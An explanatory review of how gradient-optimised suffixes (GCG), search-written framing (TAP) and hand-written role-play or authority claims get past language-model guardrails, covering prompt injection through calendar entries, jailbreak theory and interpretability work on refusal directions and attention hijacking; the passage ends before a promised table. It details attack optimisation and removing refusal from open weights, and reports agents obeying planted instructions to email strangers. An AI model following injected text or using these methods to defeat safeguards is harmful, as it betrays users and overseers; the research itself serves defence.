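# Gradient-optimised suffixes and semantic framing as attacks on the guardrails of language-model agents

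## Agents, guardrails and the two kinds of attack

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses a tool to call, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents read email, search files, move money and run code. Developers give them guardrails, a loose term for anything meant to stop unsafe behaviour, from the model's trained refusals to hard limits on what its tools can do. Attackers get past guardrails in two ways. One is to add a string of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, that a numerical search has found to change the model's response. The other is to use ordinary language, such as a claim of authority, an assigned role or a fictional setting, to make a forbidden request look legitimate.

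### Tokens and refusals

Tokens are words or fragments of words, each with an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chatbots work this way too, and Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls a chat "still just a sequence of tokens". Software first joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens that mark where each message starts and who is speaking. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

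Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge corpus, then adjust it using example conversations and people's judgements about which of several answers is better. This second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests by making refusals the likely text after them. Safety training may not remove the model's ability to give the harmful answer, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that attackers can try to recover what the training was supposed to curb.

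### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a networking event in the calendar and email the other guests the address. The software runs the model on a system message, in which the developer describes the agent's job and tools, followed by the user's request. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (it needs the calendar entry), then a tool call, which is the name of the calendar function with the date filled in, and stops. Ordinary code outside the model reads the call, looks up the entry and adds it to the conversation as a new message labelled as tool output. The model runs again on the whole conversation, including its earlier reasoning and the entry, and writes a call to the email function with the guests' addresses. The code sends the email and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the user confirming that the job is done.

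OpenAI's format guide for its open-weight gpt-oss models shows a similar exchange, a weather query, exactly as the model receives it on the second pass, as one continuous run of text. Token 200006 opens each message, 200008 separates the speaker's label from the content, and 200012 marks a request to call a tool. The guide also sets the order of priority when instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and finally tool output.

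A stranger can write part of the calendar entry by sending an invitation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a similar case, in which the user asked only who else was coming to an event. An instruction planted in the entry told the agent to email a short message to an address that the user had never mentioned, and the agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-4B, sent it. The model processed the planted words through the same computation as the user's question, and only the markers around them showed that they came from a calendar.

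SQL injection is a similar attack, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent exists for language models, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers train models to respect the order of priority, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much weight to lower-priority text.

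The clearest evidence of how weak the markers can be comes from an experiment by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different speakers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which markers surrounded a passage. Then they took a conversation about gardening, removed its real markers and labelled all of it as the user's. For passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that they were the model's reasoning and 2% that they were user text. This case study used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but user-style text labelled as tool output gave the same pattern in the other models they tried. If models work out who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, they can treat a calendar entry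 that sounds like the user as having the user's authority.

### Three layers of guardrail

The innermost guardrail is trained refusal. It is present wherever the model is used, and it can respond to requests that no rule-writer foresaw. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass secrets to a third party fail because safety training leads it to refuse. But refusal is only probable, so *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that training can make unsafe actions rarer and cannot guarantee that they never happen. Safety rules in the system message also belong to this layer, because they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

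The second layer consists of filters, separate programs that read what goes into the model or what comes out and block or allow it. Some authors use the word "guardrail" only for these. A filter can itself be a general-purpose language model whose system message sets out a safety policy and asks for a one-word verdict. Filters miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes a way to choose the filter's instructions so that the missed-attack rate stays under a stated limit while as many harmless queries as possible get through. Such guarantees generally assume that future attacks resemble the ones used for calibration, which may not hold when an attacker rewrites the attack after each failure.

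OpenAI doubts that input filters can provide much of the defence. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like routine follow-up on a company restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. In testing, the email worked half the time with one particular user request. Nothing in the wording is openly malicious, so a filter would have to know whether the authorisation was real. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

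The third layer is code outside the model that decides which tool calls go through. If the email function accepts only addresses from the user's contacts, the stranger in the calendar example gets nothing, whatever the model writes. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They want a policy engine to check every call and refuse by default, and a person to approve anything of high impact. OpenAI has built a narrower version for ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

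Limits of this kind can stop an attack without recognising it, but they have gaps. An attacker who is already in the user's contacts can still receive the email, and a user who asks for dangerous instructions in a chat window triggers no tool call for the policy engine to check.

### Who supplies the attack

In a jailbreak, the user supplies the attack, to get something that the model's safety training or policy forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the culprit as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the same distinction in terms of priority: a jailbreak is user text that tries to override the system's rules, and an injection is tool output that tries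 to override the user. (A user can also try to override a developer's instructions without wanting anything harmful. That is direct prompt injection, which NIST files with jailbreaks, under attacks by the system's main user.)

The distinction matters because a jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal, whereas an injection may request an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that would be fine if the user had asked for it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against an injection whose request looks harmless, because the model has to recognise who made the request.

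The categories can overlap, and authors define them differently. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks, treat an attack's route of entry as separate from its aim. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it also gets round an explicit safety policy. They would therefore include the calendar attack if the agent had a rule against emailing strangers, but not if the attack merely diverted the agent from its task. Rates are hard to compare between studies that use different definitions.

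### How the attacker found the words

Jailbreaks and injections can use the same techniques, and optimisation can produce readable persuasion as well as gibberish.

The best-known gradient method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), published in 2023. It edits a block of tokens, usually an adversarial suffix at the end of a request, to make the model more likely to start a compliant reply. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change a numerical score, which here reflects that likelihood. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. The basic procedure doesn't reward readable text, so the result is usually unreadable.

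TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) is also an optimiser, but it searches through natural language. An attacker model writes several candidate messages, the target responds to each, and a third model scores the responses. The program drops the weak candidates and prompts the attacker model for variations on the strong ones. Because a language model writes every candidate, the result is semantic framing, which is readable text that changes how the target interprets the situation. People also produce semantic framing by hand. NIST's catalogue of manual jailbreaks includes role-play, instructions not to refuse, and translation into languages that safety training may have covered thinly.

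Hofer and colleagues ran both GCG and TAP on the same calendar task. GCG surrounded the instruction to send the email with nonsense text, while TAP produced a coherent notice that claimed an administrator's authority. Both attacks got the email sent. The two labels can overlap, because "optimised" refers to how an attacker found the words and "semantic" to how they work on the model. The GCG string was partly semantic, since the search altered only the tokens around an instruction in plain English. An attacker can also push a token-level search towards normal-looking text by adding a penalty for strings that look odd.

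| How the attacker found the words | Jailbreak (the user supplies them) | Indirect prompt injection (a third party plants them) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | A GCG suffix after a forbidden request | GCG tokens around an instruction in a calendar entry, as in Hofer and colleagues' test |
| Natural-language search | TAP against a chat model, its original use | A TAP-written notice in the same calendar entry |
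| A person | Role-play, or a request in a rare language | David C's example of hidden text in a CV that tells a screening model to approve the candidate |

### Access, adaptation and what counts as success

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. This is called white-box access, and anyone can have it with an open-weight model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that most users of a commercial model can do and all that TAP requires. Some services fall in between because they also return the probabilities of the tokens they generate, which gives a search more information to use. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the situation. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows exactly what the user will ask and what the files contain from one who must write a single injection that works across many tasks. The second is closer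 to the position of someone who posts an injection on a web page and waits for agents to read it.

An attacker without white-box access to the target can develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, which is called transfer. An injection may also transfer between tasks, such as from a banking assistant to a travel assistant. Gradient attacks on commercial systems mostly depend on transfer between models, whereas a natural-language search can query the target directly.

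In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes their method in response to the specific defence. A filter that blocks a well-known injection phrase will stop every attack on a fixed list if they all contain that phrase, but it will miss a paraphrase. Replaying old attacks can therefore give very little evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker who can see which attempts failed.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on a judge, the rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. With agents, the judge can be a mechanical check. AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank and travel environment that Hofer and colleagues used, inspects the state of the environment after an attack to check, for example, whether an email was sent. Model judges are less dependable. In the same study, the judge inside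 TAP, which saw only the agent's first response, caught every successful attack on Qwen3-4B, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successes had succeeded. Judges that read only the agent's last message can also miss attacks that succeeded. Mia and colleagues found that a filter may clean up the final answer while the planning, stored memory or tool calls behind it remain unsafe.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Some studies report the success rate per attempt, while others report the share of targets that were breached at least once, which can be many times higher. When Anthropic published a 1% success rate for browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, it specified an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in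 each environment. It also said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

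## Theory of why each kind of attack can work

### One objective, two search spaces

The same optimisation problem describes both kinds of attack. In the notation of Hofer and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker looks for the text a that maximises

P_θ(y | C(f, a))

Here f is the text that the attacker can't change, such as the system message, the user's question and the tool descriptions. C is the rule that inserts the attacker's text a into f, for example by placing it inside a calendar entry. The target y is the output the attacker wants, and θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed. The expression is the probability that the model produces y when given the combined text. In a GCG jailbreak, f includes the forbidden request and C adds a to the end of it. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask can instead maximise the sum of these probabilities over a set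 of sample tasks, which gives a single injection meant to work on all of them.

The two kinds of attack differ in which values of a they consider. GCG considers any string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Semantic framing considers only the tiny fraction of strings that read as language. Every readable string is also a string of tokens, so at any length the best token string must be at least as good as the best readable one. But no search comes close to covering either set, so what an attacker finds depends on where the search starts and how it moves. GCG starts from meaningless filler and changes one token at a time, whereas a language model that writes candidates starts from meaningful text.

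TAP has access only to the target's replies, so it uses its judge's score (1 to 10 in Hofer and colleagues' version) as a proxy for the probability.

### How GCG searches

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They targeted a short opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely for that model. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many. Targeting only the first word would be too weak a constraint, since a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke could also make it begin with "sure".

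GCG reduces the loss, L = −log P_θ(y | C(f, a)). The loss is 0.69 if the model would produce the opening half the time, and 4.6 if it would do so 1% of the time. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the loss is the sum of their losses.

Gradients can guide the choice of suffix tokens, even though tokens are discrete, because the model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss changes smoothly with those numbers. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position in the suffix. Multiplying the gradient at one position by the difference between a new token's embedding and the current token's gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the new token replaced the current one.

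GCG uses these estimates to make a shortlist of replacement tokens for every position in the suffix. At each step, the program draws 512 single-token replacements from the shortlist at random and runs the model on each to calculate its exact loss. It keeps only the candidate with the lowest loss, which is why the method is called "greedy". To make a universal suffix, the program adds up the gradients and losses over several requests or several models.

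In the published experiments, GCG ran for 500 steps on a suffix of 20 tokens, with 512 evaluations per step, or 256,000 in total. Each evaluation runs the whole model on the whole prompt. Without the shortlist, trying every replacement from a vocabulary of 32,000 at all 20 positions would take 640,000 evaluations for a single step, two and a half times the total for all 500. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on models with about 4 billion parameters, a run of roughly 205,000 evaluations took about an hour and a half on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Optimising one injection over 18 sample tasks took almost 22 hours.

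The estimates are reliable only for small changes, but replacing a token is often a large change. In the invented example below, the current loss is 2.40, and moving one unit in the best direction would reduce it by 1 if the slope stayed constant. "Alignment" is how well a replacement's direction matches the best direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The estimated loss is 2.40 minus alignment times distance.

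| Replacement | Alignment | Distance | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 2.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| E | −0.05 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 1.20 |

The gradient ranks replacement A first, although A increases the loss. A ranks high because it is a long step, even though its direction is mediocre. Replacement B is a shorter step in nearly the right direction, and it reduces the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of GCG, because the score combines how well a replacement is aligned and how far it moves.

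Suppose the shortlist has room for three replacements. The program calculates the exact losses of A, B and C and picks B, so the mistake about A wastes one evaluation. The mistake about E is worse, because E is the best replacement in the table but its estimate is so poor that the program never tries it.

Because the method checks proposals against the true loss, it can tolerate inaccurate gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, even random proposals did about as well as gradient-guided ones.

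A second weakness comes from changing one token at a time. If an improvement needs two tokens to change together, and either change alone raises the loss, the search can easily miss it. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) say the search gets stuck this way because it chooses tokens greedily. They suspect the problem grows with model size, which would explain why GCG did worse on the larger models they tried.

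The details of the search strongly affect how often the attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, used the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG but settled on one position at each step before choosing the replacement. With the same objective, set of possible strings and number of evaluations, Zou and colleagues got the open model Vicuna-7B to output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases with AutoPrompt and 88% with GCG.

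### Compliant openings and harmful answers

A model that begins by agreeing to a harmful request may still not fulfil it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a compliant opening becomes the most likely one, the model has entered a kind of "mode" in which the harmful content will follow. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) explains the gap in this reasoning. Ideally, the attacker would maximise the total probability of all harmful answers, but there are far too many to add up. Maximising the probability of a particular opening is not equivalent, because that is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it, and some of those are harmless.

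They ran GCG with the usual target on four open models and labelled 800 responses by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but usually followed the compliant opening with an answer that was incomplete or off topic. For example, one response in the paper answers a request about planting a bomb with advice on choosing and watering seeds. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but useless answers replaced them and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

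To check whether the search was to blame, Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before, so even a perfect optimiser would have had the same problem. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) calls such a target "inconsistent", meaning that a better score doesn't reliably produce a stronger attack. In its example from Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60%, but the model then finished the reply harmlessly.

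Geisler and colleagues instead sample whole replies during the search, have a judge model score how harmful they are, and look for text that raises the average score. With this objective, GCG's success rate roughly doubled on Llama 3 8B. It rose from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. Zhu and colleagues still optimised for a particular opening to the reply, but chose openings to suit each model, and success on Llama 3 went from about 15% to 70%. A low success rate for ordinary GCG is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the attack may have failed due to a poor choice of target.

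A judge model is also a proxy, and can be a poor one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 replies. People found only 14% of the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct replies that the Granite judge counted as jailbreaks to be harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench benchmark's judge. A search that used Granite's verdicts as its reward would have collected mostly harmless text. Tan and colleagues found that the cruder method of counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success also overstates harm.

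An attacker wants an agent to take an action, but the exact tool call for that action is harder to elicit than a sentence. A tool call is long, and the function name, the brackets and every argument have to be right. If the attack makes each token of the target 90% likely, a 12-token sentence has a 28% chance of coming out exactly as written, while a 40-token call has a chance of about 1.5%. For their main experiments, Hofer and colleagues therefore targeted a plain sentence in which the agent announces that it will do what the attacker wants. In a smaller comparison on Qwen3-4B, this target led to the action in about 13% of attempts, against about 5% for the exact call.

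The sentence announcing the action did better as a target than the tool call, even though it is one step further from the harm. This is probably because the fixed text already includes instructions for calling the tools. The agent can then produce the call after announcing the action, so the attacker's tokens don't have to encode the syntax.

### Why ordinary language works

The shared objective doesn't explain why a fictional setting or a claim of authority would make a forbidden answer more likely. The standard explanation, proposed by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) in *Jailbroken*, is that safety training fails in two ways.

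The first explanation, called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a request so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text unnaturally. One such attack tells the model to start its reply with a cheerful phrase. The instruction is harmless, so training favours following it, and a refusal would be unnatural after the phrase. This attack worked on GPT-4 for 7 of 32 requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test for harm, and for 2 when a neutral greeting replaced the cheerful phrase. A second attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. It worked for 8 of the requests, and for none when the rules were reversed.

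The samples are small, but the paired controls are informative. The requests and the general form of the attack stayed the same, so the difference must come from the conflict that the wording created. The explanation also applies to GCG, which targets a compliant opening. If a model tends to continue in the direction of its first few words, forcing those words should have a similar effect whether it is done by instruction or with a string of gibberish.

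The second failure Wei and colleagues describe is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses much less data than the enormous and varied body of text from which a model learns its abilities, so the model can understand some inputs that it hasn't learned to refuse. Their main example is a request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, and one such attack worked on 34% of the 32 requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't understand the encoded requests, and the same attack worked on 3%. Because greater ability created the weakness here, Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Gibberish suffixes may exploit the same gap, since safety training in 2023 probably contained little that looked like them.

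*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the second idea, mismatched generalisation, by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, on the theory that the combined input would fall outside what safety training had covered. Its results support the idea. Wei and colleagues had also found that combinations were the strongest attacks. On a separate set of 317 requests, their best combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3.

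This evidence is indirect because Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data or weights and inferred the causes from behaviour. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two-part account a "prominent hypothesis" and said that the reasons for particular failures were insufficiently understood.

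### Role-play, claimed authority and long conversations

Role-play fits the idea of competing objectives well. The user asks the model to play a character who would answer, so refusing means disobeying an instruction that is harmless in most other contexts. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of the 32 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, but every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and under these prompts it refused even a harmless control question. This partly supports the account, because the weakness disappeared for the kind of attack the training covered. But Claude was still vulnerable to other attacks, and at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

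Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of the same idea. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes the weights but not the components. Text more typical of the bad component is evidence for it and raises its weight, much as a reader can recognise a villain from a few lines of speech.

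Suppose α is one in a thousand, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. The odds on the bad component start at 1 to 999 and double with every sentence. After ten sentences they are about even, and after twenty they are about a thousand to one in its favour. If safety training had made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

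Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. They prove that if the bad component has any weight, and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets, some prompt will bring it out. Under an additional assumption, a safety instruction in the system message makes the necessary prompt longer but doesn't prevent the attack. They also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which in their theory would shorten the prompt. The proof depends on its assumptions and covers only the model's own output, not code that blocks a tool call.

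Claimed authority is harder to explain with the two-part account. A user who claims to need something for research sets helpfulness against safety in the usual way. But an injection that asks for a harmless action has no refusal to overcome, so it must instead make the model treat the attacker's instructions as ones it should follow.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that semantic framing depends less on argument than on style. They planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning and gave a justification for doing what the attacker wanted. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but rewording the same argument removed most of the effect. If the attack worked by persuasion, the plausibility of the justification should have mattered more than its wording.

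Claims of authority work better on some models than on others. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that a generic claim to override the task often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5, then a frontier model, largely ignored such claims and continued with the user's task. The injections that succeeded against it looked like ordinary document content, or like a step the agent had to complete before finishing the job. This would fit mismatched generalisation if GPT-5's training covered blunt commands better than disguised ones, but the published tests can't confirm that it did.

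Wei and colleagues left open the question of requests spread over several turns. Wolf and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that a user can bring out the bad component over a conversation even if each message has to be short. The model's own replies become part of the text, and well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the theorem assumes a limit on how far a reply can shift the balance. It shows that enough turns would work, but it doesn't realistically estimate how many a particular commercial model would take, or show that spreading a request out is better than writing one long prompt.

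### What the theory leaves open

The theory is more specific about what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the probability p that a model's reply to a given prompt is safe. The chance that k independent replies are all safe is p^k, and the average of this over all prompts is the share that the attacker still hasn't broken after k attempts. For large k, that share is proportional to

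e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where e^(−μ) is the highest value that p reaches on any prompt, and ν is larger when fewer prompts come close to that value.

If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero, only the second factor matters, and the unbroken share falls slowly. With ν = 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve it. If even the safest prompt has some fixed chance of failing, the first factor dominates and the share falls exponentially. Halder and colleagues estimated that under GCG the highest p for Llama-3.2-3B was about 0.9. At that value, at most 0.5% of prompts would remain unbroken after 50 attempts. They found the same general pattern with AutoDAN, which produces more readable attacks.

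*Escaping Alignment* disputes part of this. It studies Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker repeatedly submits altered versions of the same request, and argues that the apparent exponential fall could be a side effect of small test sets. Any finite set of prompts has a hardest one, and after enough attempts only that prompt is left. The curve then turns exponential, even if the wider population includes much harder prompts. In the paper's own test set of 400 prompts, some survived about 10,000 attempts. If the paper is right, extrapolating the exponential from a small test would wrongly predict that a persistent attacker soon succeeds on every request, even though some requests would still be refused.

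Neither version predicts μ or ν for an untested attack, so neither can rank a gibberish suffix against a role-play prompt on a new model. In the 2023 results, the ranking of attacks varied irregularly between models. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on open models and counted a request as broken if any of the suffixes worked. By that measure, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Role-play also worked best on GPT-3.5 and failed on Claude v1.3, but encoded text worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and about as well on Claude v1.3 as on GPT-4. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can explain each of these results afterwards, but predicting them would have required knowing what each developer's safety training had covered, which the developers hadn't published.

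## What interpretability studies find inside the model

Wei and colleagues had to infer the causes of jailbreaks from behaviour because they couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude. With an open-weight model, interpretability researchers can record the numbers the model computes while producing a reply, change some of them and see whether the reply changes. Most of their work on jailbreaks uses models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

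### Activations, attention and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each updates a token's activation with its own weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. Later text therefore can't change the activation of an earlier token.

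The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation of the last token in the prompt. In a chat, the last few tokens are the markers that end the user's message and open the assistant's turn. Any information that leads the model to refuse has to reach these markers before the reply begins.

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and for each token marking the end of the instruction, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each difference is a candidate direction in activation space. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

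The strength of a direction r in an activation a is a single number, a · r, found by scaling r to length 1, multiplying each number in a by the matching number in r, and adding the products. Arditi and colleagues tested whether this strength causes refusal or merely accompanies it. When they erased the direction from every activation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

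An attacker who has the weights can make the erasure permanent and then needs no attack text. On 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84% of them, about the same as GCG achieved by optimising a separate suffix for each request. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to only 23% with its default system message but 80% without it, and someone running the model on their own machine can leave that message out.

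Later work found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found that refusals on safety grounds have a different direction from, for example, refusals because the model lacks an ability. But pushing a model along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share.

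A model can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at the end of the user's instruction, and by whether the model refuses at the closing markers that follow. Removing these markers cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%. If recognition and refusal happen at different places in the prompt, an attack can succeed by breaking the connection between them, without disguising the request.

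### How suffixes take over attention

Arditi and colleagues had found, in a preliminary analysis, that adversarial suffixes stop the refusal direction from spreading to later tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined how the suffixes do this. The researchers used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B to check the main results.

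To find how a suffix acts, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the text at a time. Blocking it to the closing markers made the attacks fail almost every time, while blocking it to other parts did so only occasionally. The loss of the compliant opening that GCG optimises for can't fully explain this, because for most suffixes the block still defeated more than 60% of the attacks when the researchers wrote a compliant opening into the reply.

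They also ran the reverse experiment, using 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one failed and one successful. They copied what attention had added at the closing markers from the successful run into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, even though the prompt still contained the weaker suffix.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. Let c be everything that attention adds to the last closing marker in a given layer, and let c_T be the portion that comes from a piece of text T. The score is

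D(T) = (c_T · c) / (c · c)

A piece of text's score is its share of the update, so a suffix with a score of 0.9 accounts for 90% of it. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind of added text, including random words, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that demands a cooperative opening. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed almost nothing to the update. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this attention hijacking.

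Suffixes that worked on more requests also hijacked attention more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where it was highest. This moderate correlation leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. The relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not simply a by-product of success.

Experiments that raised or lowered attention to the suffix support the view that this attention helps the attack succeed. When the researchers rewarded GCG for drawing attention to the suffix, the average share of requests that a suffix broke rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma, from 2% to 9% on Llama and from 35% to 39% on Qwen. To weaken the attack, they scaled down the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the closing markers to a tenth of their strength. On a test set where GCG had succeeded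 60% of the time, success fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers made the suffixes before adding the defence, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against suffixes optimised to get round it.

### Three predictors of suffix transfer

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how the suffix affects attention. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how it changes the activation relative to the refusal direction. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they ran GCG from 100 random starting points, giving 10,000 suffixes per model, and then tried each suffix on the other prompts. The four models were Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. A model labelled the answers, and its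 labels matched those of human raters 98.65% of the time.

They tested three quantities as predictors of whether a suffix would work on a new prompt:

- Refusal connectivity is the strength of the refusal direction in the activation for the bare prompt, before the attacker adds anything.
- Suffix push is how much that strength falls when the suffix follows the prompt.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions, those at right angles to refusal.

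Suppose a prompt has a refusal strength of 10, and a suffix reduces it to 3 while also moving the activation by 4 at right angles to the refusal direction. The connectivity is 10, the push is 7 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The researchers fitted a regression to 990,000 prompt–suffix pairs for each model, using all three quantities together. Each figure in the table, calculated from the regression coefficients, is the factor by which the odds of a successful attack change when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

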